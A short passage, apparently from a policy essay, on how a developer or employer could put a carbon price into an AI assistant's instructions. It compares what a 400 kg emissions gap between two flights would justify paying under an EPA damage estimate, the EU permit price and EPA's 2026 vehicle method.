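A developer or an employer could avoid some of the uncertainty by putting a carbon price in the assistant's instructions, but would first have to choose a public figure. If two flights' emissions differ by 400 kg, EPA's central damage estimate would justify paying up to $104 more for the lower-emission flight, compared with about $34 at the average EU permit price in 2025 and nothing under the method in EPA's 2026 vehicle analysis.
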